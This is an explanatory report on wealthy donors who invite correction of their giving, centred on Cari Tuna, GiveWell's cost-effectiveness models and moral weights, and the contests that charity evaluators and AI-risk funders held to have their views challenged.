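# Wealthy Donors Who Seek Moral and Evidential Correction

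## What it means for a wealthy donor to seek correction

A correction-seeking donor voluntarily sets up some way of hearing that their giving is mistaken, and sometimes acts on what they hear against their first inclination. Most people who give away large fortunes decide for themselves what the money is for. The few who seek correction may follow organisations that compare charities, pay researchers to work out which problems most deserve money, or publicly commit to principles that limit what they can later do with their wealth. The practice matters to anyone who cares how much good a fortune does. It also interests people who think about the long-run effects of AI and want to know whether the very powerful would listen to good moral advice if machines could supply it.

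George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*, gives in the ordinary way, though on a very large scale. He spent around $1 billion of his own money on the Lucas Museum of Narrative Art in Los Angeles (Palumbo and Heching, *Three cities, 16 years and $1 billion later*, 2026), which displays part of a private collection he built over five decades. He began collecting in college, when he bought an illustration of Alley Oop, a time-travelling caveman, according to the Lucas Museum's *Art and Artists*. Smithsonian magazine's *The Creator of ‘Star Wars’ Loves Art That Tells a Story* notes that several of the opening displays are devoted to artists he admires, including Norman Rockwell and N. C. Wyeth. Lucas has given a public reason for the museum, telling reporters that stories in pictures give people common beliefs, which let them work together and not kill each other (Oman Observer, *George Lucas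 unveils art galaxy at his new LA museum*, 2026). That is a reason to value illustration, which he had loved since college, but not a comparison of the museum with other uses of a billion dollars.

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had a great deal of money and no preconceived notions about where or how to give it, she recalled in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Most people told them to focus on their passions, but the advice did not get them very far. "That is not exactly the approach I was trying to take," she said in a press profile, *Facebook Fortune*. One of their early ideas was the risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth, though they had no special passion for the subject or expertise in it, Cha wrote in *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* (2014). They ended up paying for an organisation to research causes and tell them what to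 fund.

Lucas credits the people he assembled to help him build, and the project moved from San Francisco to Chicago to Los Angeles after the earlier plans failed. His purpose stayed the same throughout, whereas Tuna asked other people to help her find hers. This difference doesn't show which of them does more good with the money.

Her approach is the less common one. Coefficient Giving (2025), the adviser that grew out of her project, says that the vast majority of giving goes to areas donors choose from personal passion or experience. It gives no figure, and it has an interest in the claim because it offers donors an alternative, but few people who know philanthropy would be surprised by it.

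Several organisations recur in this report. GiveWell is a charity evaluator founded by two former hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld. It compares giving opportunities and publishes its reasoning for donors to use. It is a leading organisation in effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Tuna and Moskovitz created their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. It has no staff of its own and has given away more than $5 billion. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, became an independent organisation called Open Philanthropy in 2017, and took its present name in November 2025. It recommends most of Good Ventures' grants and now also advises other donors.

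These advisers are only partly outsiders. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have separate money, staff and governing bodies, but Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's board, and Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board (GiveWell 2017, updated December 2025). Tuna therefore helps to govern a source of correction that she set up.

### Evidential and moral correction

Evidential correction means that a donor changes what they do because of better evidence about what works, while their values stay the same. Moral correction means that a donor changes what they are trying to achieve, or whose interests they count, because of an argument or a moral judgment they trust.

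Tuna has described an evidential correction of her own. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy, her heart was in global health and development. When Coefficient Giving's staff began funding AI safety work in 2015, she was glad somebody was doing it but did not feel their urgency. She came to feel it over the years, not because of any single argument, but because evidence of AI progress accumulated and she trusted the colleagues closest to it. Another donor might come to feel that urgency for a moral reason, such as deciding that people not yet born matter more than the donor had thought, but Tuna gives no such reason. By her account, she changed her view of the world while still aiming to do as much good as possible.

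The clearest illustration of moral correction is a hypothetical in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies how the long-run future might go well. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present. You might strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest ethical reflection you would spend the money some other way, perhaps because you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance over anyone else's. The reflection would change your view of whose interests count, and by how much, without adding any new fact about presents or partners. Many people would refuse to do what their more reflective self recommends, and they could fairly object that reasoning ending in indifference to one's partner has probably gone wrong somewhere.

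A donor who funds schools in her own city might start sending the money abroad instead. This is moral correction if someone persuaded her that a child's distance from her has no bearing on how much the child matters. It is evidential correction if she had always thought that all children matter equally, but had not known how much further a dollar goes in a poor country.

A donor's grants alone do not show whether her correction was moral or evidential. Good Ventures, for example, lists farm animal welfare among its focus areas, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cari Tuna*. A donor who always believed that pain is bad wherever it occurs might start funding better conditions for hens because she learned that they very probably feel pain. Another might have known about the pain for years and only recently accepted that she should care about a bird's suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge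 that much apparent moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts: two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Some apparent moral corrections will therefore turn out to be evidential.

A donor can welcome evidence and still refuse to reconsider the aim. Such a donor could use the custom "menus" of grants that Coefficient Giving draws up for donors who want to make their own decisions, which match the donor's existing priorities. Someone who already cares about children with lead poisoning could learn from its research that contaminated spices deserve attention as well as paint. In Bangladesh, after the food safety authority acted on lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. This correction is useful and may redirect a lot of money, but the donor never has to hear that some other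 problem matters more than lead.

### Wanting whatever is best

Philosophers distinguish two ways of wanting to do good, which helps to explain why people accept one sort of correction and reject the other. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill introduce the distinction by imagining two versions of a woman called Alice. The first wants to do some particular thing, such as help the poor, fight racism or support a friend, and happens to believe that it is the best thing to do. She would carry on even if she learned that something else was best. Her motivation is *de re*, roughly "of the thing itself". The second Alice would switch, because she wants, at least in part, to do what is best, whatever that is. She is motivated by the good *de dicto*, roughly "of what is said", which might also lead her to look for what is best, with a view to changing what she cares about.

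A donor who cares about malaria prevention itself (*de re*) has good reason to want sound evidence about bed nets, because ineffective nets won't prevent malaria. But that donor has no use for an argument that the money belongs in another field. A donor who wants to do whatever is good (*de dicto*) hopes to hear such arguments.

Both versions of Alice behave identically until someone corrects them, so a donor's claim to want to do the most good is weak evidence that the donor would accept correction. Paying for advisers who are free to recommend unfamiliar causes is somewhat better evidence. A record of funding causes the donor had no prior wish to support is better still.

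The motive also comes in degrees, as Tuna's case shows. In *Facebook Fortune* she explained that the "best" causes are those where the couple's next dollar does the most good by improving other people's lives. She is open about which causes those are, and told TIME (2025) that donors who give only to causes close to them miss many other ways of helping people, especially the most disadvantaged. But she already judges causes by how much they improve others' lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the possibility that nature or beauty has value that is not good for anyone, and an argument for this would challenge her standard. They also describe people who would accept the results of moral reflection only if it could never lead them away from some preferred starting point, such as environmentalism, a particular religion, or an overwhelming concern for biological humans. Every donor probably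 has some limit of this kind, though Tuna's leaves far more room for correction than Lucas's.

### From asking to acting

Advice changes where a donor's money goes only if the donor asks for it, chooses whom to ask, receives an answer, and acts on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill write about people in general and about advice from superintelligent machines, but their reasons for doubt fit these four steps fairly well.

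Some people never ask for correction. According to Forethought, people today do not generally act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality; they want more of the things they like, including their own power. Nothing forces a rich donor to give up this attitude. As Tuna pointed out to Stanford PACS, governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, while philanthropy faces fewer such constraints. She meant this as an advantage because it leaves donors free to take risks, but it also lets them go uncorrected.

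Some donors ask for advice but choose advisers who will agree with them. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and have them carry it out, but don't ask them whether their own values are fundamentally wrong. A donor who hires a foundation director from within a favourite field does much the same.

A donor who seeks correction must also be willing and able to take in the answer. In a short summary of Forethought's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says that people might deliberately avoid reflection that threatens their identity, ideology or self-interest. Even a willing listener may lack the background to follow the argument. The full essay compares this difficulty to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

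A person can also accept an answer and do nothing. Many people come to believe they ought to give to charity and still do not. Delay is a milder form of the same failure, and careful donors do this too. Tuna said Coefficient Giving identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more data. She regrets the lost years.

A donor heeds advice when it leads them to send money somewhere they would not otherwise have sent it. Suppose a donor plans to give $6 million to malaria prevention and $4 million to an opera house, and an adviser recommends giving the whole $10 million to malaria prevention. If the donor complies, the adviser has redirected $4 million, although a press release might credit the advice with all $10 million. If the donor had already planned to give all $10 million to malaria prevention, the adviser has redirected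 nothing, even though they agree.

In real cases it can be harder to tell whether a donor has taken advice. In 2024 Coefficient Giving launched the Lead Exposure Action Fund, bringing together twelve philanthropic partners and more than $125 million. Coefficient Giving says one donor had already been exploring environmental toxins, independently decided to prioritise lead, and suggested the pooled fund. That donor followed nobody's advice in choosing the cause, though the fund may have changed which lead projects got the money. Whether the other partners took advice depends on what they would have funded otherwise, which can't be inferred from the size of the fund.

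Good Ventures raises a different problem because Tuna and Moskovitz started with no list of favourite causes and hired no staff to draw one up, which leaves no alternative plan to compare with what they did. The best evidence that they followed advice is their AI funding, which began years before Tuna felt the issue was urgent, in a field she found less intuitive than global health.

The test also covers money that donors would not otherwise have given. Donors often tell Coefficient Giving that they do not give more because they doubt they can find outstanding opportunities. If advice removes that doubt and a donor gives more, the donor has heeded the advice, whether or not it was good.

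### The question about the future

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what happens after transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. One hopeful view is that superintelligent advisers would correct powerful people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and that most of these people would then accurately understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed something like this, and thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of coming to the same understanding and motivation.

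Forethought's essay predicts that moral advice will be available but that people will not be interested in it. It suggests that the most common attitude today is probably to find the idea of open-ended reflection on the good confusing or senseless, to assume that one's present views would survive it, or to see one's idealised, more reflective self as undesirably alien. People who strongly dislike what that self recommends probably will not do it. No survey supports this claim, which rests on everyday observations of how politicians choose advisers, how people spend money on those they love, and how small a share of their income billionaires give away.

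Correction-seeking donors look like an exception because they hold real power over resources, nobody compels them to listen, and some have moved large sums because other people told them to. So it matters how rare they are, especially because Moorhouse and MacAskill think a minority who aim at the good might achieve a lot by trading with everyone else.

Why these donors are rare matters just as much. Tuna attributes it to a lack of help, saying there was really no infrastructure for donors like her and Moskovitz when they began. If she is right, many more rich people would behave as she does once good advice became cheap and easy to find, and capable AI could make it both. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute it to a lack of desire, which they do not expect superintelligent advice alone to change. The donors who tell Coefficient Giving that they cannot find outstanding opportunities support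 Tuna's explanation, but only for evidential correction. They want help finding good things to fund, and a person can want that very much without wanting to hear that their aims are wrong.

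## How charity evaluators correct a donor's choices

A charity evaluator takes an aim the donor already has, such as keeping poor children alive, and works out which programmes do the most towards it per dollar. This is mostly evidential correction. But GiveWell, one such evaluator, also has to decide how much a child's life is worth compared with a poor family's income, and no trial can settle that. A donor who follows GiveWell therefore accepts its moral judgment as well as its evidence.

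### From a programme to a grant

GiveWell starts by searching for programmes to fund. It had 60 researchers in 11 subteams in early 2026 (*How We’re Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026*, 2026) and 79 researchers by July (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Some investigate problems that GiveWell has not traditionally funded work on, such as clinics running out of essential medicines. Others invite charities to apply. The vaccination researchers asked for proposals to reach children who miss routine vaccines, evaluated more than 100, and funded 11 programmes, six of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) (GiveWell blog, 2026).

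Researchers then review the trials. The strongest evidence usually comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot who receives a programme, so any large difference later is most likely due to the programme. One large trial found that mass treatment with the antibiotic azithromycin cut child mortality by roughly 14%, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). A charity that copies the treatment somewhere else may not get the same result, so researchers must judge how strong the evidence is and how closely the charity's plan resembles what the trial tested, as GiveWell (2025) explains.

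Charity evaluators also recheck their old conclusions. GiveWell (2026) reviewed the case for vitamin A supplements, which it had supported for years, and concluded that the case had largely held up. It also began exploring whether a new randomised trial was feasible. GiveWell also reviewed GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households without conditions, and now rates the charity's main programme three to four times as cost-effective as before. GiveDirectly says new estimates of the effects on local economies, consumption and child deaths drove the increase.

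Researchers then model what a grant would achieve. For a programme that gives children malaria medicine, they need the malaria death rate among under-fives in the area, the share of those deaths that the medicine prevents, and the share of children who would get the medicine only because of the programme. They multiply these by the number of children to estimate the deaths averted, then divide the cost by that number to get the cost per death averted. The models can be simpler when time is short. For one grant covering primary healthcare, disease surveillance and hospital logistics, GiveWell finished its investigation in about six weeks and used several small models instead of a comprehensive one, according to its podcast notes.

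The estimate must then account for uncertainty and for what would have happened anyway. GiveWell discounts future benefits because circumstances may change before they arrive. It also estimates how many of the goods other funders would have bought. For example, it estimated that its $276 million grant for malaria nets in the DRC, its largest ever at the time, would lead to the distribution of about 92 million nets, of which 46 million would not otherwise reach anyone. It expected the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death. Crediting the grant with every net would have made it look about twice as cost-effective. Donors who judge charities by the number of nets they distribute unknowingly make this mistake.

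By this point the researchers have figures for deaths averted by one programme, extra income from another and years of disability avoided by a third. GiveWell uses moral weights to convert these to a single scale, then compares each programme's value per dollar with a minimum it calls its bar.

GiveWell considers the resulting numbers extremely rough (GiveWell, 2026) and uses them mainly to spot large differences. When two organisations' numbers are close, it relies heavily on other factors, such as their track records.

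### The funding bar in 2026

The bar is a multiple of a benchmark. One unit of value is the good done by doubling one person's consumption (the goods and services they use) for a year. The benchmark is about 0.003 units per dollar, based on a cost of roughly $330 per unit for someone living on $2.15 a day (adjusted for local prices). A programme at six times the benchmark produces about 0.018 units per dollar.

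GiveWell's funding bar fell from eight times the benchmark in November 2025 (GiveWell 2025) to six times by May 2026. GiveWell sets the bar at a level where it expects to have enough money for everything above it. It lowered the bar because it expected more money, not because it had found that its programmes worked any worse. GiveWell estimated that the change might lead to around $90 million of grants in 2026 that it would not otherwise have made.

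GiveWell gives a weight of 127 to averting the death of a child aged one to four. A programme that only averted such deaths could spend about $5,300 per death and still clear GiveWell's old bar, and it can now spend about $7,100. Later donors therefore do somewhat less good per dollar than earlier ones, which Coefficient Giving acknowledged when it promised GiveWell much more money. It thought donors could reasonably shift some of their giving elsewhere, but that it would be a mistake to make too much of the decline. At the same time, Coefficient Giving lowered its own bar for global health to a level it equates with roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark.

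Until November 2025, GiveWell based its benchmark on GiveDirectly's programme and called it "cash". When its estimate of that programme rose three- to fourfold, GiveWell could have raised the benchmark to match, which would have cut every other programme's multiple to a third or a quarter of its previous value. Instead, it kept the benchmark at its old level and stopped tying it to the programme. GiveWell says this preserves continuity, which is a fair reason. But donors should know that a programme rated six times as good as the benchmark is only one and a half to two times as good as GiveDirectly's cash on GiveWell's current estimates.

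### Putting a number on a life

A moral weight is the value of one outcome relative to another. GiveWell assigns a weight of 1 to doubling a person's consumption for a year. The weight for averting a death is 84 for a newborn, peaks at 134 for a child of five to nine, and falls to 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability has a weight of 2.3, which GiveWell scales down for milder conditions. Averting a lifetime of disability from clubfoot, a deformity that doctors can correct in infancy, has a weight of 30.

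In 2008 GiveWell preferred to leave major judgment calls to donors, and hoped to find the best programmes under several definitions of value. By 2017 it was asking all its staff to propose weights for different outcomes and combining the results. Staff considered life expectancy, the grief that follows a death at different ages, and how a person's economic contribution changes over a lifetime. Some consulted philosophers or looked at the figures that governments use. By early 2019 this process had produced a weight of 48 for averting a child's death and 85 for averting an adult's.

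GiveWell names two faults in that method. Its staff knew little about the lives of the people the programmes served, and the weights could change substantially from year to year just because the staff had changed.

GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation that collects data for governments and charities, to ask poor people how they value saving lives relative to raising incomes. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes the survey, which covered 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya in 2018 and 2019. Some questions were of the kind economists use to infer how much money people would accept or pay for a small change in their risk of dying. Others asked respondents to choose, from their community's point of view, between a programme that saved more lives and one that gave cash to more people. Respondents valued averting a death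 more highly, relative to income, than GiveWell's staff had. They also valued saving young children well above saving adults, whereas the staff had ranked adults higher.

About 38% of the survey's respondents chose to save children's lives no matter how much cash the other programme offered, up to $10 million, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*. This was a serious difficulty because their answers, taken literally, would push the weight on a child's life far higher than any GiveWell has used. The respondents may have misunderstood the question, wanted to look good in front of the interviewer, or meant what they said.

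GiveWell settled on weights of 100 each for a child and an adult, based on the survey and its own earlier work. This more than doubled the child's weight, but it was still lower than respondents wanted, since they ranked young children above adults.

The survey was not a useful guide to narrower age bands, and GiveWell wanted one because many of its programmes prevent deaths in infancy. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued averting deaths at different ages. GiveWell kept 100 as its starting point and used their answers to raise or lower it for each age. The donors' answers had the most influence on these adjustments, but they also affected the weight for disability, because GiveWell calculates it by dividing the value of averting a death at each age by the years of life remaining, then averaging over people aged ten and above.

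GiveWell writes, "We do not believe our current approach is satisfactory," and describes the weights as the product of ad hoc projects and practical adjustments without a clear rationale.

In January 2025 it gave IDinsight $299,083 to review newer research and test better ways of asking people how they weigh lives against income. IDinsight ran its larger pilots that May and June in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, India. Interviewers had respondents explain the question back to them, gave them time to think, warned them that hypothetical answers tend to differ from real choices, and tried reward schemes designed to encourage honesty. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent. Roughly a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said they would not give up one child's life for any number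 of extra cash recipients. IDinsight concluded that its 2019 method was still the best available.

I find it harder to blame confusion after this.

The refusals continued even after extra time and careful explanation, which should have helped people who had misunderstood the question. Many respondents defended their refusals by appealing to moral duties. IDinsight understands that GiveWell is preparing to collect more data. But if these respondents mean what they say, a better survey won't turn their view into a weight, because they refuse to make the exchange that a weight describes.

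### A malaria programme against cash

GiveWell's published figures are enough to test how much the weight placed on preventing a child's death matters. According to GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, a $10,000 gift might prevent two children from dying of malaria or double the consumption of around 15 very poor people for a year. Suppose preventing a death is worth 127 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. The malaria programme then produces 254 units of value and the cash produces 15, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

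That comparison understates the value of cash transfers because the figure of 15 people leaves out health benefits and any gain to the recipients' neighbours. GiveWell's benchmark implies 30 units for the same $10,000. GiveDirectly's programme, at three to four times the benchmark, would produce 90 to 120 units. The table shows the malaria programme under three weights that GiveWell has used.

| Weight on averting a child's death | Origin of the weight | Units per $10,000 | Multiple of benchmark |
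| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | Staff, early 2019 | 96 | 3.2 |
| 100 | Revision after the 2019 survey | 200 | 6.7 |
| 127 | Current weight, ages one to four | 254 | 8.5 |

If averting a child's death has a weight of 100 or 127, the malaria programme beats even the most generous estimate for cash. At 48 it produces 96 units against GiveDirectly's 90 to 120, which is roughly a tie. This simple sum favours cash because it leaves out the illness that malaria programmes prevent and the income they later add for children. It also holds GiveDirectly's score fixed, though part of that score comes from averting child deaths and would fall with the weight. The malaria programme probably stays ahead at every weight GiveWell has adopted, but only narrowly at the lowest.

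The funding decision is more sensitive to the weight than the ranking is. This malaria programme clears a bar of six only if the weight is at least 90, and a bar of eight only if it is at least 120. With the weight of 100 that GiveWell once used, it would have failed in November 2025, when the bar was eight, and passed in May 2026, when the bar was six.

Clubfoot comes closer to malaria's total of 254 units. The same $10,000 might correct the condition in eight children, for a total of 240 units at 30 each. Cutting the weight on a child's death to 100 would give clubfoot the higher total, unless GiveWell also cut the disability weight, which it derives from its weights on death.

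GiveWell publishes a tool that lets donors run this kind of test on its recommended programmes. A donor who values extra income twice as highly as GiveWell does can enter a 2. In the example above, that would put the malaria programme at about four times the benchmark, which is below the bar. GiveWell thought a change that large was unlikely. Before the 2025 pilots, it valued saving a young child's life at 116 times as much as doubling someone's consumption for a year, and it put a 15% chance on a full new survey changing that ratio by more than half.

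The ratio affects how GiveWell allocates funds. In 2025, 3% of the funds it directed went to programmes that aim mainly to raise incomes, and 39% went to malaria. GiveWell says its weights are part of the reason it has favoured health, but it does not regard them as the only reasonable standard. It is now considering how to accommodate moral views that give more importance to income.

### Whose values the weights contain

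One objection is that the advice repeats donors' own opinions. GiveWell asked its largest donors what they valued, built the answers into its weights, and now uses those weights to advise the same donors. This advice could correct their factual mistakes about bed nets, but it could hardly correct their moral views.

The objection is largely right about the ages of death. GiveWell counts a newborn's death as 84 and a five-year-old's as 134, so a programme that saves newborns has to save about 1.6 times as many lives per dollar to score equally well. That gap depends heavily on the views of about 70 rich people. GiveWell acknowledges that they knew little about the lives of those its programmes affect and were not very diverse in race, gender, income or country of origin.

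The objection fails for the choice between saving lives and raising incomes, because GiveWell never put that question to the donors. The ratio for comparing the two came from GiveWell's staff and from people IDinsight interviewed in Ghana and Kenya, whose answers raised it from 48 to 100. IDinsight says the results led GiveWell to give more to health charities, especially those that save young children. IDinsight has an interest in saying so, since GiveWell paid for the survey, but the size of the increase supports the claim.

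GiveWell replies that it was careful to keep drawing on its other sources, that it would ideally like the weights to come from the people its programmes affect, and that anyone can inspect its figures and substitute their own. The first two points have some force. The third works against correction, because a donor who enters their own weights will get advice that reflects the views they already hold.

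The 2019 change may be the closest GiveWell's method comes to moral correction. When donors let GiveWell choose the programme, their money shifted towards young children because people in Ghana and Kenya valued those children's lives more than GiveWell's staff had assumed. Probably few of these donors were persuaded of anything, since they only had to keep trusting GiveWell, which is easier than changing their minds.

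GiveWell's three outcomes are deaths, disability and consumption, all measured in people, so adjusting the weights cannot lead a donor to give to farm animals or AI safety instead. Advice on choosing between causes has to come from elsewhere, such as Coefficient Giving.

### What the donor hands over

Donors to GiveWell can choose how much control to keep over their money. They can name one charity, give to the Top Charities Fund, which supports four programmes with long track records, or give to the All Grants Fund, which GiveWell can use for anything above its bar, including newer and less certain work. About 95% of the money GiveWell raised in 2025 was not designated for a particular charity, a higher share than in any previous year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026).

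A donor to the All Grants Fund lets GiveWell choose the charity, country and disease, and accepts its moral weights and cost-effectiveness bar. It cannot say beforehand what the money will buy. GiveWell reported that one of its philanthropy advisers called this the hardest part of fundraising, because she can promise only that extra money will go to something at or above the bar, which at the time meant saving a life for about $5,000.

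In earlier years GiveWell encouraged donors to choose among its funds according to their own preferences. In November 2026 it recommended the All Grants Fund to everyone, because it expected to grow quickly and wanted flexibility.

Donors choose their evaluator and can leave it. GiveWell publishes its models, so a donor who suspects a mistake can look for it before deciding whether to leave. GiveWell has also promised to tell donors if it ever has so much money that it thinks they could do more good by giving elsewhere. With one large exception, though, donors who stay cannot bargain over individual grants.

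Coefficient Giving, historically the largest single donor to the programmes GiveWell recommends, generally pays the organisations directly and has kept the right to reject a grant. It relies on GiveWell partly because delegating to a partner it trusts lets it give away far more without much extra administration. It also thinks GiveWell's grants produce clearer feedback than much of what it funds itself.

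In the year to January 2026, GiveWell raised $616 million, 49% more than the year before, and directed $427 million to programmes, 8% more. Very rich donors account for most of the growth in money raised. Thirty-nine donors gave at least $1 million each through GiveWell, $360 million in total, compared with 26 donors and $151 million a year earlier. Some of this money would probably have gone to the same programmes anyway, and the totals also miss some of the donors GiveWell influenced. GiveWell has cut back on counting gifts that people make directly to charities on its recommendation, because it finds them difficult to verify.

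GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, over twice what it committed in 2025. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. On 30 November it added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, for a total of $4.5 billion over three years. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the faster giving mainly to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to spend sooner, and says Coefficient Giving also expects much more money for this sort of work in the coming years, from them and from other donors.

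$2 billion of the new money is for malaria. The Global Fund (2026), the largest international funder of malaria programmes, announced that GiveWell will start by partnering with it and that the first $55 million will go to African countries. GiveWell has also committed up to $214 million to the malaria vaccine programme of Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries. Coefficient Giving used to fund malaria grants itself on GiveWell's recommendation, but it will now give the $2 billion to GiveWell, which will make the grants.

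## How evaluators and funders pay to have their mistakes found

A donor who defers to an adviser inherits the adviser's errors. GiveWell once badly underestimated how many children malaria kills in Chad, so donors who let GiveWell choose for them were likely to send too little money there, and few could have noticed. Coefficient Giving has since promised GiveWell billions of dollars, so an error of the same size would now misdirect far more. Some advisers therefore pay outsiders or their own staff to find their mistakes.

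### Prizes for criticism

In July 2022 Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a small charity evaluator that studies how programmes affect wellbeing, criticised GiveWell's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of deworming. GiveWell had assumed that children treated for intestinal worms earn more as adults, and that this gain stays constant over time. The researchers argued that it should shrink. GiveWell expected the criticism to lower its estimate by 10% to 30%, which it thought would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. It gave the institute $20,000 for the work.

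That September GiveWell opened the Change Our Mind Contest, which invited anyone to criticise its cost-effectiveness models. Forty-nine entries met the requirement to propose a change that could materially alter the result. GiveWell awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000, and $500 to each of the other 39. Including the institute's award, the prizes came to $119,500. One researcher read every entry and listed 100 separate suggestions to track.

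Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won a first prize for their review of GiveWell's model of water chlorination. They found a probable calculation error and noticed that GiveWell had not allowed for falling disease rates when it valued future benefits. GiveWell expected to accept some but not all of their changes, which would move its estimate for one chlorination programme by very roughly 5% to 10%.

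Noah Haber won the other first prize with an argument about how GiveWell chooses among programmes. Suppose every programme on a funder's list is really worth six times the benchmark, and the funder pays for anything it estimates at eight or more. Its estimates for well-studied programmes fall between five and seven, but those for poorly studied programmes range from two to ten. The funder will then choose only poorly studied programmes and will have overrated every one it chooses, an error known as the optimizer's curse. Haber proposed estimating a range for each programme and judging it by the low end, such as the value it has only a 20% chance of falling below.

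GiveWell answered a year later in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. It agreed to publish ranges more routinely but declined to base decisions on the low end of those ranges, because it already marks down doubtful evidence before putting it into a model. For deworming, it counts only 13% of the long-run earnings gain that the main trial found, and a further penalty would push the estimate below what its researchers believe.

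Haber's rule of judging a programme by the low end of its estimated range could have changed which programmes cleared GiveWell's bar. In a simplified model of a net campaign in Uganda, GiveWell's best guess was 18 times the value of cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27. Judged by the low end, the campaign would miss a bar of eight times cash. GiveWell conceded that it would probably never learn which method is better, because nobody observes the true values. Haber changed how GiveWell reports its uncertainty, but not how it ranks programmes.

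GiveWell expected the contest to shift some money between programmes but thought it unlikely to change which charities it recommended. GiveWell estimated a dollar effect only for the critique on deworming, which arrived before it had offered anyone a prize.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI

Two funders tried to pay for arguments against their own views on AI. The Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, did so first, in September 2022. Nick Beckstead, who then worked there, wrote that a better answer could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He worried, among other things, that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow".

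The Fund estimated a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any human job at least as cheaply as a person, would arrive by 2043. It also estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, people would lose control of it and humanity would go extinct or lose much of its future potential. Anyone whose published analysis moved the 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

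These terms were unusually strict because they defined in advance what would count as a change of mind. But the Fund would still have judged whether its own mind had changed. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on the field would admit to a mistake, so he arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to review some of the entries. If the panel thought the Fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of its largest prizes, the Fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000.

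FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, so nobody found out whether it would work. The Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid out.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, ran a smaller successor, for which Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists $225,000 in prizes. The contest asked for essays on the same two questions, the date of AGI and the danger of losing control of it. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the score, and clarifying the underlying concepts counted for the rest. According to Open Philanthropy (2023), the judges' initial estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for catastrophe after AGI. An essay could therefore change a judge's estimate a lot and still leave it within the panel's initial range.

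Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes for arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to break suddenly from their training. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) also announced a separate $75,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute. He called its 2022 tournament on existential risk the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute the previous December, but none of it was for the tournament.

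A reader asked how much the entries had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that he would not interpret them as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the judges. He added that the organisation held no single view, and that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges because the contest had sought the best challenges. He did not report a change in anyone's estimate in his announcement, and he noted that the judges had sometimes rewarded a crisp argument for a conclusion they rejected.

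The judges may have been right not to change their views. Several readers thought the essay on financial markets had already been rebutted well. But a donor relying on Open Philanthropy could not tell whether its judges had weighed the criticism well or were hard to persuade. Estimates from each judge before and after reading the criticism would have helped, even if they were anonymous.

### Staff who attack their own organisation's conclusions

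Red teaming means assigning people to attack a conclusion that their own organisation holds. Between August and November 2023, GiveWell red teamed its four top charities, which provide malaria medicine, mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements, and small payments to families who vaccinate their infants. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) reports that about five researchers worked full-time on each charity for two weeks, or about 40 person-weeks in total. Most of them had little experience with the programmes, so they had fewer conclusions of their own to defend. Another five to seven colleagues who knew the programmes answered questions and tested the team's arguments, and one to four outside experts reviewed each report.

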